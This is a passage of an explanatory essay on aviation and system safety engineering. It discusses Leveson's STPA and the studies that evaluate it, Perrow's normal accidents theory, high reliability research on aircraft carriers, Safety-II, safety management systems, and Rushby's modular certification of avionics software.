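The fourth step is to work out how each unsafe action could happen. For example, a broken sensor could cause the software to block reverse thrust after the aircraft has landed, and failure modes analysis should find that cause. But the same thing can happen without a failure. Thomas (2018) describes the two signs of landing that the software on an Airbus A320 checked for: a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut, and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. If the aircraft lands in a crosswind on a wet runway, one side can touch first, leaving too little weight on the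 other strut, and the wheels can slide over the water without spinning up. The sensors measure all this correctly and the software follows its rule, so the reversers stay shut, and the aircraft may run off the end of the runway even though every part meets its specification. This happened to a Lufthansa A320 at Warsaw.

A mistaken process model can lead the crew to add to the danger. The handbook describes a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down so softly in a crosswind that the weight-on-wheels switches did not activate, so the reversers did not open. The pilots expected them to open as usual and quickly applied high engine power to stop sooner, which drove the aircraft forwards until it hit a highway embankment. An analyst who found this scenario in advance might require the software to withhold high power in reverse until the reversers were open, or require a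 warning that the crew could not miss.

Changing the landing rule is harder. If the software accepted a lighter load as proof of landing, the reversers would open sooner after a crosswind touchdown, but a misleading signal would be more likely to open them in flight. Leveson describes a similar conflict with train doors, which must stay shut unless the train is stopped at a platform, but must open anywhere in an emergency.

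An engineer could include this case in a fault tree by putting "landing logic not satisfied" beneath the loss of braking. Leveson calls fault trees inadequate only "if they focus on component failure". She claims that STPA has the advantage of making analysts ask about every command in every relevant circumstance, including commands that follow the specification. Researchers could test whether analysts find more this way by giving different teams the same system to analyze.

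### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson and Thomas say that there are many such comparisons, and that in all of them STPA found every scenario the older methods did and many more, at much lower cost. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), an FAA-sponsored review of the method, summarises about 60 published evaluations and uses.

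The comparison closest to a controlled test took place at MIT in 2020. Separate teams of professionals analysed the same cooling system, which included automation and human operators, using STPA, fault trees or failure modes analysis. None of them knew about incidents that had occurred after the system entered service, which helped guard against hindsight. Only the STPA team found the critical design flaws behind those incidents, including unsafe automatic behaviour in some circumstances and mistaken assumptions about the operators. But the comparison covered only one system, and only one team used each method, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the method rather than the team's skill.

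In a 2017 comparison by MIT and the US Air Force, separate expert teams analysed a drone with automation for detecting and avoiding other aircraft. One team used STPA and the other used a functional hazard analysis, which starts from the ways each function could go wrong. The researchers divided unsafe coordination between controllers into nine types. The functional analysis did not cover five of them, which accounted for about 45% of the known hazardous scenarios. Within the other four types, it missed 55% of the scenarios that STPA had identified, so overall it covered only about a quarter of the scenarios. However, at least part of the list that the researchers used to score the functional analysis came from the STPA results, so the scoring can show what the functional analysis missed but not what STPA missed.

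Engineers at Rolls-Royce tried STPA in 2014 on an engine control system for a large airliner. The system had already been through the standard analyses, independent reviews and two years of flight testing. They found 30 more causes of unsafe behaviour, and the company had to make several late design changes. One of the problems was a catastrophic common-mode failure involving the engine, its controls, its sensors and the environment. The methods in the last section are supposed to catch shared causes like this, so the result is evidence that they can miss the problems they are meant to find. The comparison was not equal, though, because the STPA analysts came second and could concentrate on what was left.

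Other companies report similar results. Embraer engineers analysed an aircraft's smoke control system with STPA and standard methods in parallel, and found additional accidents that could arise from interactions between parts. L3Harris, an American defence company, reported that STPA identified relevant hazards six times faster than standard techniques.

Thomas and Van Houdt also organised their own evaluation. About 20 FAA specialists, with experts from the European and Brazilian regulators, the International Civil Aviation Organization and NASA, learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already gone through standard assessment. They then compared their findings with problems that had appeared in service. Thomas and Van Houdt report that the participants found real flaws that professional teams had overlooked. In a survey afterwards, more than two-thirds gave a favourable answer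 to every question, and all agreed that STPA was better at exposing critical assumptions about people and automation. Most thought it would have caught the problems of the 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, but this is weak evidence because everyone already knew what the problems were, and some respondents had missed part of the discussion of the accidents.

Advocates of STPA produced much of this evidence. Thomas co-wrote the handbook, and Van Houdt was one of the project's FAA sponsors. Most of the published uses they cite are presentations at workshops on STAMP and STPA, where people who had abandoned the method had little reason to speak. The evaluation did not include a full certification project, and it reports that success is limited without trained staff and an experienced facilitator. The results also depend on the analyst's skill, since someone who considers all four types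 of unsafe action for every command can still fail to think of a wet runway. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to construct scenarios, partly because new practitioners get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

### From more scenarios to fewer accidents

Even a fair comparison of how many scenarios each method finds would not show whether STPA prevents accidents. Some scenarios may never occur, and studying them leaves engineers less time for component faults such as a worn seal. The best evidence that the extra findings matter comes from events after the Rolls-Royce analysis. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, engine controls with the same intended functions, from other manufacturers or aircraft programmes, went through approval without STPA. In two events in service, such controls unexpectedly shut down both engines in the way the earlier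 analysis had predicted. The changes made after the second event, including new software and procedures, matched those the STPA analysts had proposed years before. Two events are few, and nobody died in the first, but a prediction made in advance is stronger evidence than a long list of possible scenarios.

Leveson answers demands for statistical proof by arguing that major accidents are too rare to wait for. A run without accidents may mean only that the dangerous conditions have not yet arisen, and it tends to make people overconfident. Aviation's low accident rates, which she also cites as evidence for a systems approach, support her case less than she suggests. She herself writes in the 2026 paper that standard safety engineering has long explained accidents as chains of failures, and that aviation companies have used STPA for only ten to twenty years. Much of the credit must go to work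 that combined attention to the whole system with the older analyses she wants to supplement.

STPA also gives no probability of a loss. In the landing example, it identifies the dangers of blocking reverse thrust on the ground and allowing it in the air. A designer choosing the load that counts as a landing would also want to know how often aircraft land lightly on one side and how often the sensors give a misleading reading. STPA cannot determine whether mechanics should check a standby channel every ten hours or every thousand.

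Leveson answers that the accuracy of calculated risks is controversial for complex systems. Software and people do not fail at random, so a probability assigned to either may be little more than a guess, and the 787 battery figure shows that even a hardware estimate can be far off. She would rather remove a hazard than estimate its risk. If a designer gives two hoses connectors that cannot fit each other, nobody needs to know how often a nurse would mix them up. Her argument is persuasive where a hazard can be removed, and the FAA already declines to assign probabilities to software errors or crew mistakes. It is less persuasive for pumps and sensors, because engineers can measure their failure rates and someone has to set their inspection intervals.

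Those parts also have to work. The claim that reliability is unnecessary applies to a machine that can stop safely, such as a factory robot. An airliner halfway across an ocean cannot stop, so it needs at least one working engine, however well its controls are designed. The assurance company DNV agrees with Leveson on the main question, but acknowledges in a footnote to its *Reductionism vs Systems approach* that reliable parts and redundancy can be important for safety, though not sufficient.

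Leveson does not dispute this. STAMP treats a component failure as one of the things a system must control, and redundancy as one way to control it. In the later chapter *Integrating Safety into System Engineering* of her book, she describes how engineers first set constraints for the whole system, then divide it into subsystems and assign each its share. Once the specifications are detailed enough, teams can build the parts independently. The wheel-speed sensor therefore still needs a specification and a test, but the analysis of the landing determines what that specification should contain.

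According to the same chapter, engineers need a new or updated safety analysis if the system or its surroundings change, or if someone reuses a part in another system, because accidents often follow when a change undermines the assumptions behind a safe design. Leveson therefore wants people to check those assumptions throughout operation. But she rejects Hollnagel's Safety-II and the theory of high reliability organisations, partly because she thinks operators can adapt to the unexpected only if designers have given them the information and controls to do so.

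## The view that people and organisations produce safety in operation

Leveson thinks designers can foresee and control most of the dangerous interactions in a complex system. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, thought this was impossible in some systems. In his book *Normal Accidents*, he wrote, "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

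Perrow's theory depends on two properties of systems. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see, or cannot understand in time. It has tight coupling if a change in one part quickly alters many others, leaving little slack for recovery. Perrow classed a dam as tightly coupled but simple, and a university as complex but loosely coupled. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and he held that such systems will eventually have accidents that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare.

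Perrow argued that good management can't solve the problem, because tight coupling and complexity require opposite kinds of control. Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues (2019) summarise his argument in *HRO and RE*. Trouble spreads quickly through a tightly coupled system, so the organisation needs central control. A complex system needs decentralised control, because the people closest to the trouble must be free to work out what is happening. Perrow thought that no organisation could provide both for long, and that society should not build a system with both properties if an accident would be catastrophic.

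Extra safety devices may not help, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an additional safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

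They accept Perrow's diagnosis but think he gave up too soon. They argue that he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, when designers can also substitute a harmless material, remove needless complexity or loosen the links between parts. Designers also don't have to predict every cause of an accident to limit the harm. A shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing why the ship might sink. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because it predicts an accident at some unspecified time, so thirty years of safe operation at a plant would not refute it.

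### What researchers saw on aircraft carriers

In the mid-1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that had fewer accidents than Perrow's theory seemed to predict. Karlene Roberts writes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin were the first members, and that the organisational theorist Karl Weick soon joined them. The group called the organisations it studied high reliability organisations. The first were the US air traffic control system, a Californian electricity company and two Navy aircraft carriers.

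An aircraft carrier launches and lands planes on a short, moving deck, among fuel and live weapons. Many of its sailors are about 20 years old, and almost the whole crew changes every 40 months. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts had expected a rigid hierarchy, but *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) reports that flight operations often ran without one. The lowest-ranking sailor on deck had the authority and the duty to stop flying immediately on seeing danger. Superiors might criticise the decision afterwards, but they did not punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly praised one who was right. The researchers' answer to Perrow's dilemma was that an organisation can run by rank most of the time and hand authority to the people nearest the danger when events move too fast for that.

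The crew's handling of the arresting gear, which stops landing aircraft, shows how they caught mistakes. Four engines control the gear's cables, and sailors must set each one for the incoming aircraft. Setting an engine for too heavy an aircraft can pull out the tailhook, and setting it for too light a one can let the aircraft roll off the end of the deck into the sea. Separate teams set the engines by hand in different compartments, people in two other places repeated the settings, and as many as a dozen listened in. By April 1987, the *Enterprise* had made 250,000 of these landings, with about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong one. Experienced sailors thought the whole fleet had made six or seven serious errors in 20 years, from which Rochlin and colleagues estimated a rate of about one in a million.

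The four teams worked separately so that they would not all make the same mistake, just as engineers separate redundant computers. The control tower was a shared weak point because a wrong order from there could reach every team, and the Navy had added further checks there.

Much of the crew's knowledge was not in any manual. The written rules warned against repeating past mistakes but rarely explained how to fit all the tasks together, and each ship did this a little differently. Rochlin and colleagues concluded that "no armchair designer" could set out all the relationships between tasks. ZOG, a computer system the Navy tried to introduce on the *Carl Vinson*, would have worked as intended only if someone had first entered almost complete knowledge of how the ship operated. Sailors learned from long-serving petty officers and from practice at sea. When the Navy cut two weeks from one ship's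 training to save money, the researchers saw visibly higher risks to people and equipment.

These observations cannot establish which practices made the carriers safe. Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, explains that the group deliberately chose organisations that already performed well and never intended to test a large sample. Perrow also accused the researchers of getting too close to the people they studied. One children's intensive care unit tried out the ideas by giving its bedside nurses more training and more authority to make decisions. Mortality fell during the change, though other causes may have contributed. According to Haavik and colleagues, the unit's leaders had to work hard to protect the new arrangement from the rest of the hospital, and the unit eventually went back to its old ways.

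### How work drifts towards danger

The freedom to adapt can also make an operation more dangerous. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described work as moving within three limits: the cost beyond which the organisation fails, the most effort people can sustain, and the point beyond which the work is no longer safe. Managers press for more output at lower cost, and workers look for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures move the work towards the safety limit. People notice cost and effort every day but seldom see how much safety margin they have left.

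Layers of protection make the margin even harder to see. If a mechanic skips one of two independent checks, the other will usually catch any mistake, so the shortcut seems harmless. The mechanic responsible for the other check may reason the same way. Leveson, drawing on Rasmussen, adds that people usually discover the limit only by crossing it, and may cross it many times without an accident.

Such shortcuts are often sensible given the demands of the job. Dulac and colleagues cite studies of operators, including some in nuclear plants, who regularly modified their instructions because they could not otherwise have handled the workload in the time available. The people involved may also not see how their actions combine. In his analysis of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* accident, Rasmussen found that the people making decisions about the ship, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and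 the timetable did not know how their decisions affected one another.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar process among the engineers who worked on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 with seven people on board. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and the designers had not expected hot gas to reach and damage them. When engineers found damage after an early flight, they studied it, decided that there was still enough safety margin and accepted it. The shuttle kept returning safely, so they accepted more damage on later flights. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The engineers did not think they were breaking any rules, and their decisions went through the proper reviews. Bourrier notes that Vaughan attributed the process partly to pressure on NASA's budget.

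The shuttle programme came to routinely grant waivers that allowed the shuttle to fly with problems engineers had not fully resolved. Dulac and colleagues report that more than 3,000 waivers were in force at any time, and that the shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could lead to its loss, some of them with backups.

Drift is a serious difficulty for anyone who relies on operators' skill. Crews that adapt well and crews that drift both depart from the written procedure, and both usually get the job done. Bourrier asks how an organisation can tell good adjustments from bad ones but leaves the question open. Her fieldwork at four nuclear plants does suggest that managers can influence how often workers make informal adjustments. Workers made them often at some plants and rarely at others, and she concluded that some organisational designs encourage rule-breaking more than others.

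### Studying what goes right

Hollnagel proposes studying ordinary work before anything goes wrong. He belongs to the school of resilience engineering, which took shape in the early 2000s. Cooper (2020), in the critical review *The Emperor has no clothes*, notes that the school's ideas also go by names such as Safety Differently. Hollnagel uses the name Safety-I for the effort to make as few things as possible go wrong. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, recommend changing the aim to ensuring that "as many things as possible go right".

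One reason to study successes is that they far outnumber failures. If a task fails once in 10,000 attempts, someone who studies only failures learns from one case and ignores the other 9,999. Weick described safety as a "dynamic non-event", meaning that people constantly make small corrections, which nobody notices because nothing then happens. Hollnagel objected that nobody can count non-events, and preferred to call each success an event so that researchers could observe it. Haavik and colleagues think this is mostly a play on words, but a useful one, because it draws attention to everyday work that managers and designers rarely see.

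Hollnagel also believes that success and failure both come from the adjustments people make because instructions never quite fit the situation. When an airliner is running late, for example, the crew may shorten its briefing, a controller may offer a closer runway, and the first officer may update the flight computer while the aircraft is taxiing. These adjustments usually help the flight leave on time, but one day they may combine so that nobody notices the computer still holds the take-off speeds for the first runway, even though everyone has worked much as usual.

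Hollnagel calls this kind of combination functional resonance. Analysts using his Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) map the activities in an operation, how each one varies and how the variations could reinforce one another. *Resilience Engineering*, a page from the University of St Andrews, groups FRAM with Leveson's STAMP because both deal with the behaviour of a whole system instead of individual failures.

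EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, published a white paper on Safety-II in September 2013, according to Safety Differently's *What Safety-II Isn't*. Two years later, Portugal's air traffic control provider began an observation programme in the tower at Faro airport. Observers watched normal operations, focusing on what controllers did that helped, and discussed each session with them afterwards.

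### A checklist for a higher altitude

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 hit a flock of geese after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust from both engines at about 2,800 feet. The airline had a checklist for losing both engines, but its writers had assumed the failure would happen above 20,000 feet, where a crew would have time to try to restart the engines. This crew had about three and a half minutes and got through roughly a third of the list. Captain Chesley Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine in the tail that generates electricity, almost immediately, although the checklist put that step much later. He decided the aircraft could not reach a runway and landed it on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived.

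Resilience researchers can fairly cite this case, because the procedure did not fit the emergency and the crew would have run out of time if they had followed it in order. But the crew also depended on the aircraft's design. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the accident, found that Sullenberger's decision to start the auxiliary power unit early kept the flight computers' stall protection working.

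### Safety management systems

Regulators can require an airline to find out how its operation really works, though they can't write a rule that produces good judgement in an emergency. Finding this out is one purpose of a safety management system, which the UN's aviation agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), requires airlines to have. The FAA adopted its own requirement for airlines in 2015 and extended it in 2024 to charter and commuter operators and some manufacturers.

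Under the US rule, employees must have a confidential way to report hazards. A pilot might report that crews keep misreading a taxiway sign at one airport, even though nobody has yet turned onto the runway by mistake. This works only if people are willing to report. According to Leveson, when agencies in some industries rewarded the groups with the fewest accidents and incidents, people hid the less serious incidents, nobody investigated them, and serious accidents increased.

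Flight data monitoring can reveal problems that nobody reports. An airline collects the recorded data from its routine flights and searches for unusual events, such as approaches that are too fast or too steep. ICAO requires such a programme for airliners above 27 tonnes, while US airlines take part voluntarily. If fast approaches to one runway become more common over a year, the airline can detect the drift while every flight is still landing safely. The data may not show the reason. Crews may have become careless, or controllers may be keeping aircraft high to avoid other traffic, so someone has to ask the people involved.

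Management of change starts before an airline alters the way it works. The US rule requires an airline to analyse hazards when it introduces a new system, changes an existing one or develops new operating procedures. An airline that wanted to cut ten minutes from its aircraft's time at the gate would have to consider which checks crews and mechanics might rush, and monitor afterwards whether its precautions were working.

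The research in this section was only one source of these rules. Leveson traces safety management systems in engineering to the mid-twentieth century, and Bourrier claims only that high reliability research inspired, perhaps indirectly, some measures such as voluntary error reporting. Many safety management practices are also designed to detect things going wrong. A monitoring programme flags a fast approach, whereas a Safety-II researcher would also ask how crews recover from approaches that start badly.

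### Leveson's objections and the replies

Dulac and colleagues argue that the Berkeley group chose the wrong organisations to answer Perrow. Air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. Controllers work in separate sectors with limited handovers, and they keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it causes harm. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. A deckhand has authority only to stop operations, which requires little coordination. In a more complex system, people who act alone on a problem may make things worse elsewhere.

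This objection is strong for air traffic control. Rochlin and colleagues themselves say in a note that civil controllers stay far from the limit and follow fixed rules such as five-mile spacing. The objection is weaker for aircraft carriers. Dulac and colleagues write that peacetime carrier operations have no goals that conflict with safety, but Rochlin and colleagues saw such conflicts every day. The ship carried so many aircraft and spare parts that moving them around the deck became more dangerous, and officers argued over the competing demands of missions, training and maintenance.

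In another reply, a study of the Tenerife air disaster, Weick argued that coupling and complexity can change with the situation. On an aircraft carrier, an officer planning the next day's flights has hours to correct a mistake, while one guiding an aircraft onto the deck has seconds. The crew also creates some of the slack, for instance by running units below capacity so that they can take over if one fails.

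The charge that high reliability researchers confuse reliability with safety is partly about wording. Dulac and colleagues object when the researchers call operators reliable for breaking a rule to prevent an accident. Rochlin had already called the "high reliability" label unfortunate in 1993, in a passage that Bourrier quotes, because it implied an absolute and static standard of performance, whereas the group was studying how people managed a demanding technology. He thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but a company may still take the label to mean that consistent work is safe.

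Bourrier says that the term has become a marketing label. Leveson goes further and says that organisations that followed the principles "religiously" have had some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years, citing inquiries into the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Two cases, whether disasters or well-run carriers, are too few to establish whether the principles work or cause harm.

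Leveson objects that "things going right", as Safety-II uses the phrase, could mean almost anything. Passengers may enjoy a flight, or a hospital may increase its profits by cutting staff, and neither makes anyone safer. If the phrase means only that no accident happens, then Hollnagel's claim that things going right matters more than things not going wrong is empty, because the two are the same. Hollnagel elsewhere narrows the phrase to "acceptable outcomes", which would rule out a hospital that saved money by endangering patients. But someone then has to decide which outcomes are unacceptable, which is the first step in Leveson's method. An acceptable outcome can also be misleading. If a crew lands safely after a dangerously fast approach, an airline that counted the landing as a success would be encouraging drift towards unsafe practice.

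Leveson is less convincing when she says she cannot understand Hollnagel's claim that things happen in basically the same way whatever the outcome. Her own example of a drug missed before surgery illustrates the claim, since the nurse was following her usual practice. To understand the omission, investigators had to learn how the nurse and her colleagues normally worked, as Hollnagel recommends.

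Leveson also argues, in a longer version of her paper from 2020, that Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. She says they try to prevent accidents in advance and keep people in systems because people can adapt. The history of fault trees and military system safety supports her claim about prevention. Hollnagel's position is milder than the contrast between Safety-I and Safety-II suggests. His page on *Resilience Engineering* says its founders proposed it as an alternative to the conventional view of safety "or as a complement".

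Their real disagreement is about how much of a system's safety designers can specify in advance. Leveson accepts that people must deal with the unexpected, but says they can do so only if they can tell that something is wrong, get accurate information in time and have some way to intervene. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement. The operators lost the instruments they needed to see what was happening and the power they needed to act, and their training could not make up for it. Leveson therefore thinks engineers have to design for resilience.

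Resilience researchers reply that a design is always incomplete, so the people who run the system have to finish the design every day. On the carriers, much of the coordination that kept the crew safe was unspecified. This supports the researchers' view as a description of at least one complex operation, but it doesn't show that designers could not have specified more. If a crew regularly departs from a procedure, Leveson would look for a change in the system that makes the departure unnecessary or harmless, while a resilience researcher would first ask what the crew achieves by it and might want to preserve it.

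Neither side can say how often adaptation will fail. *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II* (Aven, 2022) finds that the literature on Hollnagel's and Leveson's approaches deals with risk only to a limited degree.

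## Can a part be certified apart from the aircraft it goes into?

Neither Leveson nor the resilience researchers think safety is a property of components. If it were, a regulator could approve a part once and let anyone install it. Companies still have a strong financial reason to get as close to that arrangement as they can. A supplier of thrust-reverser software, for example, could make its case to the FAA once, and each aircraft manufacturer that bought the software would only have to show that it fitted the rest of the aircraft.

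The FAA's approval of an individual article does not cover its installation in an aircraft. An altimeter with a Technical Standard Order (TSO) authorisation, for example, still needs a separate approval for installation, and the FAA warns that meeting even several TSOs cannot ensure that an installed article will comply with the airworthiness rules.

In *Modular Certification* (2001), John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, examined how much further regulators could go. Airliners had traditionally carried a separate computer for each function, such as the autopilot or flight management. This stopped faults from spreading and let engineers argue for the safety of each function more or less independently, but the duplicated hardware was expensive. Manufacturers were moving to integrated modular avionics, in which several functions share a computer. Rushby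 thought they would get the full benefit only if they could also reuse the safety argument for each program, which the certification rules did not allow for.

### Concorde's tyres

Engineers already built aircraft from separate parts with defined interfaces and informally reused arguments from one aircraft on the next, which gave some reason to think parts could be certified separately. But an interface describes how parts affect each other in normal operation, and much of certification is about what happens when they malfunction.

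Rushby's example is the tyres on Concorde. In normal operation, the tyres carry loads between the aircraft and the runway, and they give off heat inside the aircraft once the undercarriage has retracted. The requirements for a tyre follow from these interfaces. It must bear the aircraft's weight, survive a long, fast take-off run and disperse water. A supplier could test all of this without an aircraft. However, a disintegrating tyre can throw debris that penetrates a fuel tank in the wing, and nobody specifies an interface between a tyre and a fuel tank.

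The same tyre might not pose this hazard on a different aircraft, and the only way to find out is to examine it on that aircraft. Rushby concluded that modular certification "in its most general form" is infeasible.

Engineers could not fully assess a tyre's safety apart from the aircraft even if a regulator also made suppliers describe the debris from a burst. The weight and speed of the fragments would help engineers trace the effects of a burst in a particular risk analysis, but they would still need a drawing of the wing to know what the fragments could hit. The description would also cover only the kinds of failure that someone had thought of.

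Limiting separate certification to software isn't enough to make it work. The program that controls a thrust reverser is safe or unsafe because of what it makes the reverser do, so Rushby thought it "completely unworkable" to certify the program separately from the reverser.

### What one program may assume about another

In the version that Rushby defends, engineers certify each program for a particular aircraft, but they don't examine the programs together. Suppose one program controls an engine and another controls its thrust reverser. When engineers study the reverser's program, they rely on a written list of assumptions about the engine controller, and they separately check that the engine controller satisfies the list. They study the engine controller the same way, using a list of assumptions about the reverser's program. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning.

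The reasoning is circular and can go wrong. Suppose the engine controller guarantees to send a thrust reading if it receives the position of the reverser's doors, and the reverser's program guarantees to send the position if it receives a thrust reading. Both guarantees hold if neither program ever sends anything. Engineers usually solve this by showing that both programs start correctly, and that each keeps its guarantee at any moment if the other has kept its own up to that moment. Rushby cites a rule for circular arguments, published by the computer scientist Kenneth McMillan, that has been proved sound with a theorem-proving program.

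Computer scientists had used this reasoning to show that programs work correctly. Certification also has to show that they can't go badly wrong, even when other things are already going wrong. Rushby therefore splits each program's guarantees into a normal one and one or more abnormal ones, which describe what the program will still do after a failure. A simplified set for the engine and reverser might look like this:

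| Level | Engine controller | Reverser's program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (normal) | Thrust follows the pilots' setting, and the reverser's program gets a current thrust reading | The doors move on command when thrust is low enough, and the engine controller gets their position |
| 1 | Thrust follows the pilots' setting, but the reading may be missing or wrong | The doors stay where they are, but their reported position may be missing |
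| 2 | A mechanical backup controls the engine or shuts it down | A separate lock holds the doors in place |

If the thrust reading stops or becomes corrupt, the reverser's program has to detect this and respond safely, such as by holding the doors still. Its safety can no longer depend on the reading. It may still depend on the engine being under control, but this adds little work because engineers have to establish that for the engine controller anyway. Some programs need no assumptions about their neighbours and stay safe even if a neighbour's behaviour looks malicious.

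Now suppose a fault inside the engine controller stops the thrust reading, so the controller drops to level 1. The reverser's program also drops to level 1, holds the doors still and stops reporting their position. In a bad design, the engine controller might respond to the missing door position by dropping to level 2 and shutting down the engine.

Rushby calls this a domino effect and proposes a rule to prevent it. Engineers grade a program's internal faults by severity, using the same levels. If those faults are no worse than level 1, and every program it interacts with meets its level 1 guarantee or a better one, then the program must also meet its level 1 guarantee or a better one. The same applies at every other level. To satisfy the rule, the engine controller would have to keep controlling thrust without the door position, perhaps by estimating it from other data or using a default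 value. Both programs would then stay at level 1.

The rule affects small programming decisions. Rushby advises that no program should let another control its progress. For example, if the engine controller has to wait for the reverser's program to acknowledge each thrust reading, a failure in that program may leave the controller waiting indefinitely.

A failed program can send bad data or do its own job badly. On a shared computer, it could also overwrite another program's memory or use up the processor's time. A failed program can't be relied on to avoid this, so the shared computer and its data network have to prevent it, which is called partitioning. Separate computers provide partitioning physically, while a shared computer has to control which resources each program can use and when. Partitioning also lets a function have a backup that keeps working when its main program fails, so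 a broken engine controller can still meet an abnormal guarantee.

Partitioning on a network depends on subtle algorithms, and Rushby describes proving them correct as quite challenging in a later set of slides, *Modular Certification Research Activities*. But engineers need to do this only once for each network design, however many programs later use it. Partitioning may therefore be the best example of safety work that engineers can finish before they know which aircraft will benefit.

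It has no effect on the machinery that the programs control. A reverser door that moves while the engine is at high thrust is dangerous even if the two programs never exchange data. Rushby's slides list two requirements that follow from the machinery: no reverse thrust in flight, and no door movement when thrust is above flight idle, the lowest setting used in the air. He sees no way of "avoiding the need for holistic analysis here". Engineers have to study the engine, the reverser and the aircraft together, then turn the results into requirements for each program.

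What "safely" means in a program's guarantee therefore depends on the aircraft. Holding the thrust reverser doors still after a lost reading is safe only if the aircraft can stop without reverse thrust, which depends on its brakes and the runway. With Rushby's method, engineers don't have to examine every combination of programs, but they still have to consider the aircraft to determine what each program must not do.

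Rushby also suggests that the method could make Perrow's theory more precise. One of Perrow's two properties, tight coupling, might correspond to difficulty in ruling out domino effects. The other, interactive complexity, might correspond to a list of assumptions that is too long and complicated. If so, engineers who cannot write down what each program assumes about the others would have reason to simplify the design before an accident happens.

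### What suppliers can reuse

RTCA, an American body that writes standards for aviation electronics, published DO-297, its guidance on integrated modular avionics, in 2005. The European Union's regulator, EASA, accepts it with some additions in *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018). The arrangement closely resembles Rushby's. The maker of the shared computer, or platform, publishes a "usage domain", an exhaustive list of the conditions users must meet for the platform to perform as documented. Each program's supplier shows that the program stays within the usage domain. Whoever combines the programs then checks the whole set, and the aircraft manufacturer integrates the result with the aircraft.

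DO-297 calls a system composable if adding a new program does not invalidate anything engineers have already verified about the existing ones. With good partitioning, the supplier can test the new program on the platform by itself and take credit for the earlier verification of the others.

EASA wants functions on a shared computing platform to be as well isolated as they would be on separate computers. It is concerned that one platform failure can disable several functions, that identical modules can contain the same design error, and that programs that work separately may not behave as intended together. Such shared causes also undermine redundant channels. The platform's maker cannot rule them out on its own because their effects depend on which functions the aircraft manufacturer puts on the platform.

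Regulators have disagreed about how much formal recognition a component should receive. The FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2010) allowed the agency to issue an acceptance letter for a component, which later projects could then use without a detailed examination of its compliance data. EASA considers such letters incompatible with its system and gives formal credit only for a component that holds the European equivalent of a TSO authorisation. A manufacturer may reuse other evidence from an earlier aircraft but must show that it is suitable for the new one.

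The FAA has since moved towards the European approach. It released a draft replacement for its guidance on 4 May 2026, according to *Final Documents/Your Two Cents* (2026), a bulletin from ARSA, the trade association for aircraft repair stations. The draft, *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, has no chapter on acceptance letters and sets out the same three routes to credit as EASA: step-by-step qualification within a project, reuse from earlier projects, and a TSO authorisation. Under all three, the company seeking approval must show that each component's installation is consistent with its function, interfaces, usage domain and limitations. Even a platform with a TSO authorisation may be technically inadequate for a particular system.

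For software by itself, the main American guidance is the FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), which the agency still lists as active. It covers components such as operating systems and software libraries. For each objective in the software guidelines DO-178B, the developer states how much of the work it has done, what it has assumed and what remains for the user. The developer may assume, for example, that the user will keep the same compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. If the user changes the compiler, the user gets no credit for the objectives that relied on this assumption.

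Some of the work nearly always remains. The developer usually can't finish analysing timing and memory use, or testing the software on its final hardware, because these depend on the computer and the other programs. The developer must also analyse how the component's behaviour could harm a user's system, and keep a list of its users so that they can share reports of problems in service.

The FAA issues an acceptance letter for a component only after approving a product or piece of equipment that contains it. If the component stays unchanged and within the limits in the letter, a later project may be able to use it without another FAA review of its data. But the FAA must emphasise in the letter that acceptance in one project "is not approval in any other project". New users have to evaluate the component's effects on their own system, and the FAA may review the data again if it finds a concern.

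One early case was a voice coder, a program that digitises and compresses speech for an aircraft radio. Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) reports that the radio was certified on a Delta Air Lines Boeing 737-800 in October 2004, and that the acceptance letter for the coder followed in January. The acceptance applied to particular hardware, so anyone who moved the unchanged code to a different processor would have to repeat some of the qualification.

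### An electric motor for any car

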